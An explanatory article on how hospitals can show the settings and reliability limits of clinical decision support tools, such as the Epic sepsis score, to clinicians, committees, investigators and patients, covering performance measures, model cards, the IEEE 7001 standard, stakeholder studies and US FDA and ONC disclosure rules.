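# Showing the settings and reliability limits of clinical decision support systems to the people accountable for them

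## What decision support systems are and what it means to show their limits

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient, such as an alert, a risk score or a recommendation. It usually runs inside the electronic health record, the program where a hospital keeps its notes, orders and test results. Some systems are simple enough for a pharmacist to write out by hand. Others are statistical models that combine many measurements, or assistants that answer questions in prose. A clinician normally still makes the decision and answers for it. Other people, such as the committee that approved the software and whoever chose its settings, must also answer for their decisions. All of them are *accountable users*, meaning people who must answer for a decision to use, configure, approve or act on the system.

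The people accountable for a decision support system need to know its operating parameters and its reliability boundary. The *operating parameters* are the settings that determine what it does in use: its version, inputs, the score that triggers an alert, timing, rules and, for language models, the instructions and sources. The *reliability boundary* marks the patients, places, data and period for which somebody has shown that the system's performance holds. Outside that boundary, either somebody has found that the performance does not hold, or nobody has checked and the system may still work well.

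### Three systems, with their settings and a limit of each

The first example is a drug-interaction rule. A doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the record software displays a warning that the two together can cause bleeding. The rule's operating parameters are the list of interacting drugs, the date of that list, the severity grade at which a warning appears, the parts of the record that the rule reads, and when it runs (for example, when the doctor opens or signs the order). One reliability boundary is the completeness of the patient's medication list. If the patient also takes ibuprofen from a supermarket and nobody has entered it, no warning about ibuprofen will appear, and the doctor will see the same screen as if there were no interaction.

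A sepsis score is a statistical model. Sepsis is organ damage that follows when the body's response to an infection goes wrong, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US maker of record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Each site first tuned the model to its own past patients. The model then scored each patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The version, the tuning, the 15-minute interval and the score that triggers an alert are all operating parameters. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one, so "the Epic sepsis score"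 can refer to either model.

The model's clearest reliability limit is that, according to the developer's guidance, it cannot give accurate predictions in the first hour unless a complete blood count has come back. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the visits with sepsis met the criteria for it during that period, compared with about 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and run the test, so the same limit affects some more than others.

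The third system is an assistant built on a language model. A junior doctor types a question about an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and the software writes a two-paragraph answer. Its operating parameters are the model and its version, the standing instructions the vendor or hospital wrote, the documents it can search, and whether it can read the patient's record. Suppose the hospital loaded its dosing guidelines in January and the pharmacy revised them in March. Until someone loads the revised guidelines, answers about the affected drugs are outside the reliability boundary, even though they read as fluently as the other answers.

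### The measures, in plain words

Someone has to choose the sepsis score at or above which a decision support system interrupts a nurse with an alert or recommends action. This score is called the *threshold*. If a hospital lowers it, the system flags more of the patients who have sepsis, but also more of those who don't.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags. To compare hospitals fairly, Wong and colleagues found the score threshold at each site that gave 60% sensitivity in predicting sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert only at Michigan.

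*Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged. At Michigan it was 83%, so 17 of every 100 patients without sepsis set off an alert. For a nurse responding to alerts, the more important figure is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which was 13% at Michigan.

The model's positive predictive value at Michigan is only 13%, despite its 83% specificity, because most visits don't involve sepsis. Of 1,000 visits, after the first-hour exclusions, about 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of those, or 25. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or 163. That makes 188 flagged patients, of whom 25 (13%) have sepsis. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 6 true cases and 168 false ones, and its positive predictive value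 would fall to about 3%. A positive predictive value is therefore of little use unless readers know where it was measured.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis in adult primary care patients* (2022) reports a case where calibration was poor. At a Dutch teaching hospital, 163 of 440 patients had sepsis, and the ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.5, so the model's predicted risks added up to only about 109 cases, a third fewer than occurred.

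The Dutch test was also an *external validation*, a test of a model on patients from a place or period not used to build it. Epic's first sepsis model shows why people insist on such tests. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it; 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled the outside studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites individual validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures may have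 been right for its three sites, in which case the mistake was to assume they would hold everywhere else.

AUROC is also limited because it summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, while a hospital uses only one. (The studies in that meta-analysis used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.) For this reason, *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) also calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value, measured at thresholds that matter in practice.

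The last two terms describe how people use a system. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, as when a nurse acts on a sepsis alert for a feverish, confused patient but sets aside the same alert for someone who has just run up the stairs. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. For example, a doctor might start antibiotics because the sepsis score is high, although the examination found only a broken wrist. The rate at which clinicians accept a system's advice does not measure either, because a clinician who accepts all advice, including wrong advice, will have a high rate.

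### Explaining an output is different from disclosing a limit

People use "transparency" to mean at least three things. The first is explaining why a particular output arose, such as a patient's score being high because of her heart rate and age. The second is disclosing how the system is set, including its version, threshold and other operating parameters. The third is disclosing where the system is reliable. Showing a system's settings and limits requires both disclosures, which an explanation can accompany but not replace.

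Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, draw a similar distinction in their advice to development teams. They put the causes of a single prediction and the general workings of the system under "Transparent Design", and put calibration, uncertainty and robustness (whether performance survives missing data, new places and later years) under "Operable Design". They also report that clinicians in earlier interviews regarded a certainty score as a sort of explanation. Bakumenko and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't separate the two, because clinicians don't. That seems right as advice about what to build, but it is risky as a way of checking what a hospital has received, because a vendor can supply a polished explanation screen, call the product transparent, and leave out everything about where it fails.

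This could happen with the sepsis score if a hospital left first-hour scores on the screen. Suppose a man arrives in the emergency department, and forty minutes later, before the laboratory has run his blood count, his score is 9. The display lists his normal temperature, steady blood pressure and age of 35 as the reasons. Suppose the explanation is accurate by the test Bakumenko and colleagues describe, in which removing the inputs that an explanation names should change the prediction substantially. The nurse then knows why the score is 9, but she does not know that a first-hour score without a blood count should not be trusted, and the list of reasons has probably made her more confident in it. She also does not know whether the hospital's alert threshold is 14 or 37.

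An explanation of a score can sometimes reveal a limit of the system. The first Epic model used antibiotics among its predictors, which Wong and colleagues suggest may have contributed to its poor performance. A doctor who saw "antibiotic ordered" among the reasons for a high score might realise that the score partly reflected a colleague's suspicion of infection. But the doctor would already have to know what to look for. Likewise, the nurse could have noticed that her list had no blood count if someone had told her that it mattered.

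### Where the practice of disclosure came from

*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (Marchesini, Everson and Smith, 2023) describes how US government requirements for decision support have developed since 2010, when the certification programme for health record software first adopted a criterion for it. The original criterion required the software to apply rules, generate alerts and care suggestions in real time, and count the alerts that users responded to, but it did not require the software to show its limits. In 2012 a federal advisory committee recommended that decision support also display its source or citation, adapt to the patient's context, appear at a relevant point in the work, and reach users who could act on it. Health record software came to offer a short list of *source attributes*, or facts about the tool: a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funder, and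 the date of the last revision.

That list works reasonably well for a drug-interaction rule, because a pharmacist can look up the citation and judge whether the rule follows from it. The list is much less useful for a statistical model, whose limits depend on the patients in its data and on how it performed when tested elsewhere.

A format for that kind of information came from general machine learning. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Spitzer, Raji and colleagues, 2019) recommended that developers release each model with a *model card*, a short structured document stating the model's purpose, data, performance and limits, to make intended uses clear and discourage use where the model is a poor fit. The version that circulated in 2018 gave two non-medical examples, a model that detected smiles in photographs and one that detected toxic comments in text. *Model Reporting for Certifiable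 AI* (2023) lists the card's nine sections, which cover the model itself, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, the measures chosen, the training data, the test data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and caveats and advice. The breakdown of results by group and condition matters most for a reliability boundary, because a single accuracy figure would hide a group for which the model does badly.

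Medicine took up the idea, for example in the Model Facts label for clinicians. When US officials proposed a longer list of source attributes in 2023, Marchesini and colleagues cited model cards among the guidelines behind it and compared the list to a nutrition label. The final list had 31 items, and The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. A rule finalised in October 2026 removes the list, effective 28 December.

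Model cards have two relevant gaps. First, the original guidance predates general-purpose models, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, so it fits the language-model assistant poorly. Second, a card describes a model as its developer released it, and the developer cannot know which threshold a hospital will choose or how the model will behave after local tuning. This second gap affects even the sepsis score, since a card from Epic could not have contained either of Michigan's figures, the 14 or the 13%. The 2023 proposal partly addressed this gap. It would have let users write and revise attributes themselves, and it had entries for performance on local data, though only "if available".

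### Why accountability requires visible limits

The case for this disclosure is that a person can fairly be held accountable for a decision only if they could have known when not to trust the tool. The argument has the following premises.

1. It is fair to hold someone to answer for a decision only if they could have known the facts that should have changed it.
2. When the decision leans on a tool, one such fact is that the tool is unreliable for this patient.
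3. Nobody can read that fact off the output. A score of 9 looks the same with a blood count behind it and without one.
4. So the person has to learn it some other way, and those who hold the information are mostly the developer and whoever tested the system locally.

If the premises hold, people who want a clinician to answer for using a system must first make its limits accessible to the clinician. The test is whether the clinician could have known those limits, so it excuses a doctor whose hospital had the warning in an appendix on a vendor's website that no one on the ward had heard of, but not a doctor who ignored a plain warning on the screen.

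Clinicians do learn how a tool behaves by using it, which is a possible objection to the third premise. After some months, a nurse will have a fair idea that most sepsis alerts are false alarms. But patients can be harmed by mistakes made while nurses are learning this, and nurses learn very little about the kinds of patient they rarely see.

The more serious objection is that knowing a system's limits is not enough to make it fair to hold someone accountable. A nurse who has all the figures for the 188 patients flagged in 1,000 Michigan visits knows that 163 of the alerts are false, but not which ones. Hospital policy may oblige her to respond to every alert, and she has no say over the threshold. Holding her accountable for a missed case because someone had shown her the positive predictive value would be unfair. It would arguably be worse than if nobody had shown her anything, because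 the disclosure would now serve as evidence against her.

This objection is correct, and it limits what the argument can establish. Fair accountability requires visibility, but it also requires the time and power to act, which no label supplies. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on the medical AI blog Nonalgorithmic, reports that US regulators gave a related reason for dropping the 31 attributes, which was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. The post accepts this point about bedside use but argues that the clinician on a night shift was never the main reader. Some of the public comments on the rule argued the same, naming a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams as the real audience. Those teams have time, and they have powers that the nurse lacks, such as refusing a purchase, raising a threshold, or arranging for the laboratory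 to run blood counts sooner.

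## Working out who is accountable and what each needs to know

To show a system's settings and limits to the right people, a hospital should start from the decisions people make in using and overseeing the system, rather than from their job titles. One person often makes several kinds of decision (a doctor who treats patients may also sit on the software committee), and some decisions turn out to have no one responsible for them. The procedure has four steps.

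1. List the decisions that people make about the system, from buying it to switching it off. For a sepsis alert, these include which wards get it, which threshold it uses, when to install a new version, what to do when it fires, and what to do about a patient who looks ill when it hasn't fired.
2. Write a person's name beside each decision. "The IT department" is too vague, since everyone in it may believe that someone else chose the threshold.
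3. For each decision, ask which facts would change it if they were different. The person needs those facts and can do without the rest.
4. Work out when the person makes the decision and how much time they have. That settles when the information has to arrive and how long it can be.

Naming the people accountable for a sepsis alert takes work because the alert has several parts. The vendor built the model, the hospital chose the threshold, and another company may supply the software that sends the alert to a phone. The White House's *notice and explanation* guidance, now archived, called for notices to identify who designed each component and who uses it. A hospital also has to name the individual responsible for each part, which will reveal any setting that nobody is looking after.

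Many facts about a system can be left out because they would not change the decisions of the person being informed. A nurse whose hospital requires her to respond to every alert will do the same thing whether the threshold is 14 or 37, so the number is of little use to her when an alert fires. She does need to know what it means when no alert fires. In the Michigan figures from Wong and colleagues, 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis, and about 16 of those would never trigger an alert at a threshold of 14.

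For a sepsis alert, the procedure gives something like this:

| Who | Decision | What they need to know | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | Whether to examine, test or treat this patient, with or without an alert | Whether the score is valid yet; how often alerts are false on this ward; how many cases the alert misses; how to override it | Before the first shift with the tool, then whenever the score is on screen | A line or two beside the score, with a link to more |
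| Engineer or informatics lead | Threshold, wards, timing, version; when to switch the alert off | Inputs and where they come from; tuning data; sensitivity and number of alerts at each possible threshold; known faults | Before launch and before every change | Full technical record with a log of changes |
| Hospital review committee | Whether to buy, approve, keep or withdraw the system | Local test results by ward and patient group; missed cases; staff time that alerts will take; who owns each setting; what the vendor won't disclose | Before approval and at fixed reviews | A few pages, with the full record attached |
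| Incident investigator | What contributed to the harm and what should change | The score, inputs, threshold and version at the time; what the screen displayed; what staff did | After the incident, from data that the system stored beforehand | Time-stamped log, plus the guidance in force that day |
| Patient or public | Whether to ask questions, request a review or complain | That the hospital uses the software, and for what; who makes the decision; whom to ask | Before or during care, and after an incident | Short plain notice and a conversation |

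Patients are not accountable for the system, but the table includes them because everyone else in it is accountable to them.

The people in each row may need to know different things about the same limit. For example, the sepsis score has a limit in the first hour, when the blood count may not be back. The nurse needs to see, next to the score, that the count is missing. The informatics lead needs to know about the limit early enough to hide first-hour scores. The committee needs to know how many local patients it affects, because that affects whether the alert is worth having in the emergency department. An investigator needs to know when the count came back and when the score appeared. A patient probably doesn't need to hear about blood counts, but should know that staff don't wait for the software before they act.

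### A standard that grades transparency for each group

IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, has a standard that also treats people's needs separately. IEEE 7001-2021 was published in March 2022, is free to read, and applies to medical diagnosis systems as well as robots (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*). It covers five groups: users, the broader public, people who certify a system, people who investigate accidents, and expert advisers in legal or administrative cases (IEEE Standards Association, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*). Each group has its own scale, which in the draft runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5 (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021, *IEEE P7001*). Each level names a property, and an assessor checks whether the system has it.

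Level 3 for users, as reproduced in *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), requires that a user can get a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done. A sepsis alert would reach this level if a nurse could click on it and see which measurements had raised the score. In the draft's version for robots, Level 2 for accident investigators requires a log with the date and time of every sensor reading, user command and movement. The nearest equivalent for a sepsis alert is a log of the vital signs and laboratory values that the model read, the scores and alerts it produced, and what staff clicked.

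A system graded high for one group may be graded low for another. If it is at level 3 for users and level 0 for investigators, the nurse can see tonight why the score is high, but nobody will be able to reconstruct the reason in three months. Winfield and colleagues warn that "compliant with P7001" is misleading on its own, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. They also recommend recording why a group does not need a higher level. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the fictional manufacturer decides that investigators don't need a log of the robot's reasons, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A hospital could record its reasons in the same way for every cell in the table above where it decides to provide little information.

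The standard is less helpful on reliability limits. Its levels for users cover explanations of behaviour, while evidence about testing comes under the levels for certifiers. The standard's five groups of recipients also don't quite fit the informatics lead or the review committee. Schor and colleagues report that its definition of "designers", the people expected to provide transparency, includes operators, decision-makers and procurers, and so covers these two roles. They do have to inform others, but they depend on the vendor for much of what they know.

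Schor and colleagues also asked 22 people who design software what they thought of the user levels. Each considered one of the first three levels in a scenario about either content moderation or credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate, and half found it appropriate only under certain conditions. One engineer complained that nobody could judge whether a system provided "accessible information", the requirement at level 1, without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know. The complaint seems fair. The standard can specify what kind of thing a hospital should provide, such as a manual, an explanation or a log, but the hospital has to look at the decisions to work out the contents.

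### What people ask for

Another way to find out what people need is to ask them, as Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) did in six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, reported in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*. They chose 31 of 44 applicants: 11 health professionals, 4 software developers, 3 medical students, 6 patients, carers and parents, and 7 administrative, communication and research staff. Four more people joined from the fourth workshop onward, and attendance ranged from 20 to 29.

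The participants began by writing their concerns on sticky notes, without a framework. In the second workshop they sorted cards, each labelled with one kind of transparency, into "essential", "useful" and "accessory". They then rated, from 1 to 10, how much of each kind they would need before accepting AI in five situations. They repeated the ratings after a technical briefing, put questions to lawyers, and finally voted on concrete proposals.

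In the card sort, 84% of participants rated the ability to request human review of an automated decision as essential, and nobody rated it as accessory. A statement of the model's confidence, an explanation of the deciding factors and documentation of the training data each got an essential rating from 68%. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that 25 people took part and that the gap between 84% and 68% is four people.

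"Concrete examples and limits", the item closest to a reliability boundary, got only 32%, but the panel did care about limits. The items ranked differently when the participants later rated how much of each they would need. Limits averaged 8.07 out of 10, only a little below human review at 8.24, and the model's confidence came top at 8.66.

The average requirement rose with how far the AI intervened in care. It was 6.54 for a chatbot that informs patients, 7.18 for a tool that summarises documents for clinicians, 7.44 for triage, 7.68 for diagnosis and 7.71 for treatment. More than half of the rise was between the chatbot and the summarising tool, and the difference between diagnosis and treatment was negligible. Ratings of individual items typically had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points, so participants disagreed with one another far more than the averages differed.

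The technical briefing made no detectable difference, with the average for each situation moving by at most 0.25 points. The briefing lasted at most 20 minutes and covered methods of explaining AI outputs and the limits of those methods. Bjelogrlic and colleagues take the result as a reason not to treat training as a substitute for building transparency into the system. A null result from one short talk is weak support for that advice, though the advice may well be right. The researchers acknowledge that a longer or different course might have had an effect.

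These are the stated preferences of volunteers at one hospital, so they can't show what staff elsewhere would ask for or whether the information would help anyone. A doctor may ask for a confidence figure and still follow the system's wrong advice, and only experiments that vary the display and count the errors can detect this. People can also turn down information that someone else will need. The Geneva panel rejected a proposal to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. An incident investigator would want that record, but the panel's listed roles did not include an investigator.

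*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with a narrower group: eight clinicians at Dutch specialist and academic hospitals and eight people who develop or introduce AI in health care. Each participant looked at three descriptions of the same model: a model card, a Model Facts label, and the TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use to report prediction models in journals.

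Clinicians and experts agreed on much of the content. Both wanted to know which patients the training data included and left out, so that clinicians could compare them with their own patients, and both wanted specific warnings about misuse. Clinicians found the AUROC hard to apply and preferred sensitivity and specificity at thresholds that matter for treatment. They also wanted to be told when a result was good enough to act on. Experts put more weight on showing the uncertainty of each prediction, so that clinicians could recognise an unusual case.

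The experts also said that developers often fill in the limitations section vaguely. A developer without much clinical background may not know which limitations are dangerous, so a hospital has a practical reason not to leave that section to the vendor. The experts suggested writing it together with clinicians.

The two groups disagreed about whether the software should enforce its intended scope. The experts thought it safest to block predictions outside that scope, or at least to display a pop-up. Some clinicians said that they could judge the scope themselves, and several doubted that tired colleagues would read another pop-up. One pointed out that an age limit would sometimes exclude the wrong patients, because some people in their sixties function like someone over 70, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests.

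Of the three formats Mingels and colleagues showed participants, the first page of the Model Facts label was the most liked and the model card the least. But everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected their preferences, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks.

An earlier American study, *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022), produced a similar list. A team led from the University of Michigan interviewed 46 clinicians, administrators, developers and other staff at one academic medical centre while designing a label for predictive models. The team used the example of an imaginary model that decided which hepatitis C patients should get expensive treatment first. The interviewees needed to know who had developed the model and who else used it, how the developers had built it, whether anyone had reviewed and updated it,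 and which populations it had been tested on. Most did not have time to assess statistical methods, so they looked for the names of institutions they trusted.

Judging a system by who else uses it is understandable but risky. Many hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model, yet it did poorly in outside studies. A label should name other users only if it also reports what they found.

The Michigan team then interviewed ten experts in predictive models, clinical care and health equity, who raised two further questions. They asked what the model was for, since predicting which patients will be expensive can be used to get them treatment or to keep them from it. They also asked how the model related to existing inequality. The 46 earlier interviewees had mentioned fairness but had not made it a priority, so a hospital that asked only its users would have left both questions off the label.

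Priorities differ between occupations too. For *Transparency in Healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 812 managers, health professionals, patients and technical workers in Europe. Which patients the test data under-represented was among the top concerns of health professionals and patients, but it came 9th out of 24 for managers and 15th for technical workers. The Dutch AI experts, by contrast, had brought up imbalances in the data without prompting. This is probably because they worked on health care AI, whereas Spagnolli and colleagues did not require their managers and technical workers to be employed in hospitals. A hospital's informatics lead may be closer to the Dutch experts, but it would be safer to ask them about their priorities.

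### Whether clinicians take the blame for other people's settings

Vendors and hospitals tend to say that the clinician makes the final decision. Many people worry that this leaves clinicians to take the blame for tools they don't control. A nurse doesn't choose the threshold, can't examine a proprietary model, and may learn about a new version only after the hospital has installed it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), a nurse practitioner says that clinical tools sometimes arrive with no explanation.

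Manufacturers also have a reason to emphasise the clinician's role. According to *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), some describe their product as "clinical support only", under human oversight, to put it in a lower risk class. Regulators may then examine it less closely. In effect, the clinician's supervision replaces some of the regulator's checking, even though overstretched staff are likely to trust the tool too much at some point. The Geneva panel's favourite safeguard, making every automated decision open to human review, has the same drawback. Someone has to do the reviewing, and that person is the obvious one to blame when a mistake gets through.

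The usual reply is that professional judgement remains the clinician's own, and clinicians insist on this. Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare and interviewed 11. Ten of the 11 preferred alerts that let them opt in to a recommendation over alerts that made them opt out, and interviewees repeatedly said that they must be able to overrule the tool. In the survey, 75% would trust AI advice about a stable patient but only 44% about a critically ill one, so they wanted to rely most on their own judgement where a mistake could do most harm. Clinicians who claim the right to overrule a tool can hardly deny responsibility for how they use it. Doctors also rely every day on laboratory analysers without knowing in detail how they work, and are still expected to interpret the results.

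Clinicians are accountable for decisions about the patient, but not for the software's settings, just as a laboratory is accountable for its analyser. Suppose a hospital sets its alert threshold at 37 and two patients each score 20, so no alert fires for either. One has a fever, confusion and low blood pressure. A nurse who does nothing because no alert fired should answer for that, since the signs were there without the software. The other patient looks well and collapses four hours later. A threshold of 14 would have produced an alert, but without one the nurse had no reason to act. Whoever chose 37 should explain that choice. They may have a good reason, for example that a lower threshold would have sent nurses to so many false alarms that other patients suffered.

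In the difficult cases between these, the patient had a few faint signs and the nurse worried less about them because there was no alert. It then matters a great deal whether anyone had told her how many cases the alert misses. This is why the table assigns that figure to her and the choice of threshold to someone else.

Courts may divide responsibility differently. Bjelogrlic and colleagues list liability among the subjects their lawyers discussed, but report no conclusion about it. People want to know who is responsible for a mistake, and in the survey by Spagnolli and colleagues that question ranked consistently across all four groups. Of the respondents asked where they would look for the answer in the EU's instructions for use, a 12-section document that providers of high-risk AI must supply, 50% chose the section on risks and 38% the section on human control. The researchers concluded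 that no section really covers it. A hospital can fill part of that gap by publishing the list of decisions with the names, or at least the posts, of the people who answer for them.

### One document or several

A hospital with five kinds of reader can write one document for everybody or a version for each. With a single document, nobody can say afterwards that they received a different account, the hospital has only one text to update, and a suspicious nurse can read what the committee read.

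Readers have trouble finding information in the document. Spagnolli and colleagues gave each respondent the list of section titles and two of 24 questions, and asked where they would look for the answers. For 14 of the 24 questions, no section received as many as half the responses (the paper's text gives the number as 16, but its published percentages give 14). One of the 14 was which patients the device is not recommended for, which is about as close as a lay question gets to asking about the limits of reliability. For that question, 44% chose the section on performance with specific groups, 21% chose risks and 13% chose intended purpose. Respondents were often confident even when they disagreed with one another about where to look. The test covered only the titles, so people might do better with the full document, though a nurse on a ward has less patience than someone answering a paid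 survey.

Participants in the Dutch interviews wanted information in layers, with a summary first and more detail on request. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, likewise separates transparency for users and affected people from transparency for experts. It also lists the risk that transparency methods will change over time, which can cause problems in layered documents.

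Suppose the committee raises the sepsis threshold from 14 to 20 because nurses are complaining about false alarms. The informatics lead updates the technical record, but the card on the ward still gives the old sensitivity of 60%, which is now too high. A nurse who reads the card will be too easily reassured when no alert fires. If a patient comes to harm, the hospital will have two conflicting official documents, and everyone involved will be able to cite whichever supports their own account.

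Versions can also contradict each other without anybody changing a setting, because a shorter summary is more likely to leave out an important exception. For example, the summary "tested at four health systems" is accurate, but a reader will take it to cover every patient there, even though the full record shows that the evaluation excluded the first hour.

Layers are still the better choice, provided that every shorter version comes from one master record. The informatics lead should own the master. Whenever a setting changes, the ward card, the committee's pages and the patient notice should be reissued together, with the same version number and date. Each figure on the card should link to its line in the master. Facts that differ between hospitals, such as the threshold, should come from the live system where possible, so that nobody has to remember to retype them. Before each release,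 a clinician and an engineer should compare the shortest version with the full one and check whether the short version would lead a nurse to treat any patient differently.

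## Checking what the law requires to be disclosed

A hospital can decide most of what goes on a ward card or into a committee's file, but the law requires some of the contents. The law also affects what the hospital can find out, because the vendor holds many of the facts and may not share them unless a law or contract requires it. The answers to four questions determine which duties apply to a system.

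1. Is the software a medical device? If it is, the manufacturer answers to a device regulator for its evidence and its labelling.
2. Is it part of certified record software? Until 28 December 2026, US certification rules oblige the vendors of such software to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool they supply.
3. In which country do clinicians use it? The same drug-interaction rule can be outside device law in the US and inside it in the EU.
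4. Who owes the disclosure, and to whom? Most duties run from the vendor to the hospital or its clinicians. A few fall on the hospital, which has to meet them even if the vendor tells it nothing.

### When US law exempts decision support from device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and software meant to help diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In December 2016 Congress took some decision support software out of the definition, through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software is exempt only if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

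1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or gives the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
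4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. This guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version dated 6 January. It is not binding, so developers can satisfy the criteria in other ways, but they can't ignore the criteria, because those are in the statute.

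The criterion on images and signals depends partly on how continuous the data are. The FDA counts readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs taken at separate moments. A sepsis score that reads temperatures and laboratory results from the record could therefore meet the criterion, while one that analysed the trace from a heart monitor would be a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is also not exempt, however simple it is.

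FDA interprets the criterion on recommendations as covering software that offers options, but not software that issues one specific output or directive. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is a tool that suggests a particular approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

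### What a clinician must be able to review

The independent-review criterion is the one that deals with disclosure. To satisfy it, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling (the instructions and other material that come with it) should give the clinician four kinds of information:

- The purpose of the product, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for.
- The inputs it needs, in plain language, with how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have.
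- How the developer built and validated it. This includes the general method, the data, and the results of clinical studies, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients and to see which groups have untested or highly variable performance.
- For the patient in question, the relevant facts and the unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

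The last two items describe most of a reliability boundary. A vendor who followed them for the sepsis score would tell clinicians which hospitals had tested it, and would note beside a first-hour score that the blood count was missing. FDA applies the recommendations whether or not the algorithm is proprietary, so trade secrecy does not justify leaving out the basis of the software's recommendation. FDA also warns against overloading the reader, and suggests putting the facts most important to the decision first and offering further detail on request. Some developers may need to run user tests to check that clinicians can review the basis.

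The recommendations cover inputs and logic, but they are weaker on operating parameters because they omit the alert threshold and any tuning a hospital has done. A vendor could follow all four recommendations and still leave a nurse unaware of her hospital's threshold. The guidance is for developers, so the hospital has to provide this information itself.

Software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot qualify for the exemption through disclosure. FDA does not consider such software to meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias, both when people follow wrong advice and when they fail to act because no prompt appeared.

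Several of FDA's examples pair a slow decision with a fast one. A tool that estimates the risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but the same tool remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA likewise treats estimating mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning beforehand, more leniently than predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements to escalate care.

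A sepsis alert is meant to get treatment started early, so it seems to be a device under FDA's interpretation, however well the vendor documents it.

The exemption gives vendors a reason to be open, since a product that explains the basis of its recommendations well enough can avoid device regulation. But the vendor is the first to judge whether its own explanation is good enough, and FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale. Before buying, a hospital should therefore ask each vendor in writing whether the product is a device. If it is, the hospital should ask for the labelling and any FDA authorisation. If it isn't, the hospital should ask for the material that lets a clinician review the basis of a recommendation. If a vendor claims the exemption but can't produce this material, its claim is doubtful.

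### How the 31 source attributes came into US record software

A different part of the US health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs the certification programme for health record software. Vendors take part voluntarily but have little choice in practice, because hospitals in some Medicare programmes must use certified software, and nearly all US acute care hospitals outside the federal system use it. A certification requirement can therefore affect almost all of these hospitals.

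ONC (2024) published its final HTI-1 rule in January 2024, with revised requirements for decision support. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of a predictive tool, which covers technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The sepsis score meets this definition, but a drug-interaction rule that pharmacists wrote from published evidence does not, and had a shorter list of attributes to disclose. Vendors did not have to offer predictive tools, but those that offered them had to tell users enough to judge whether the tools were fair, valid and effective.

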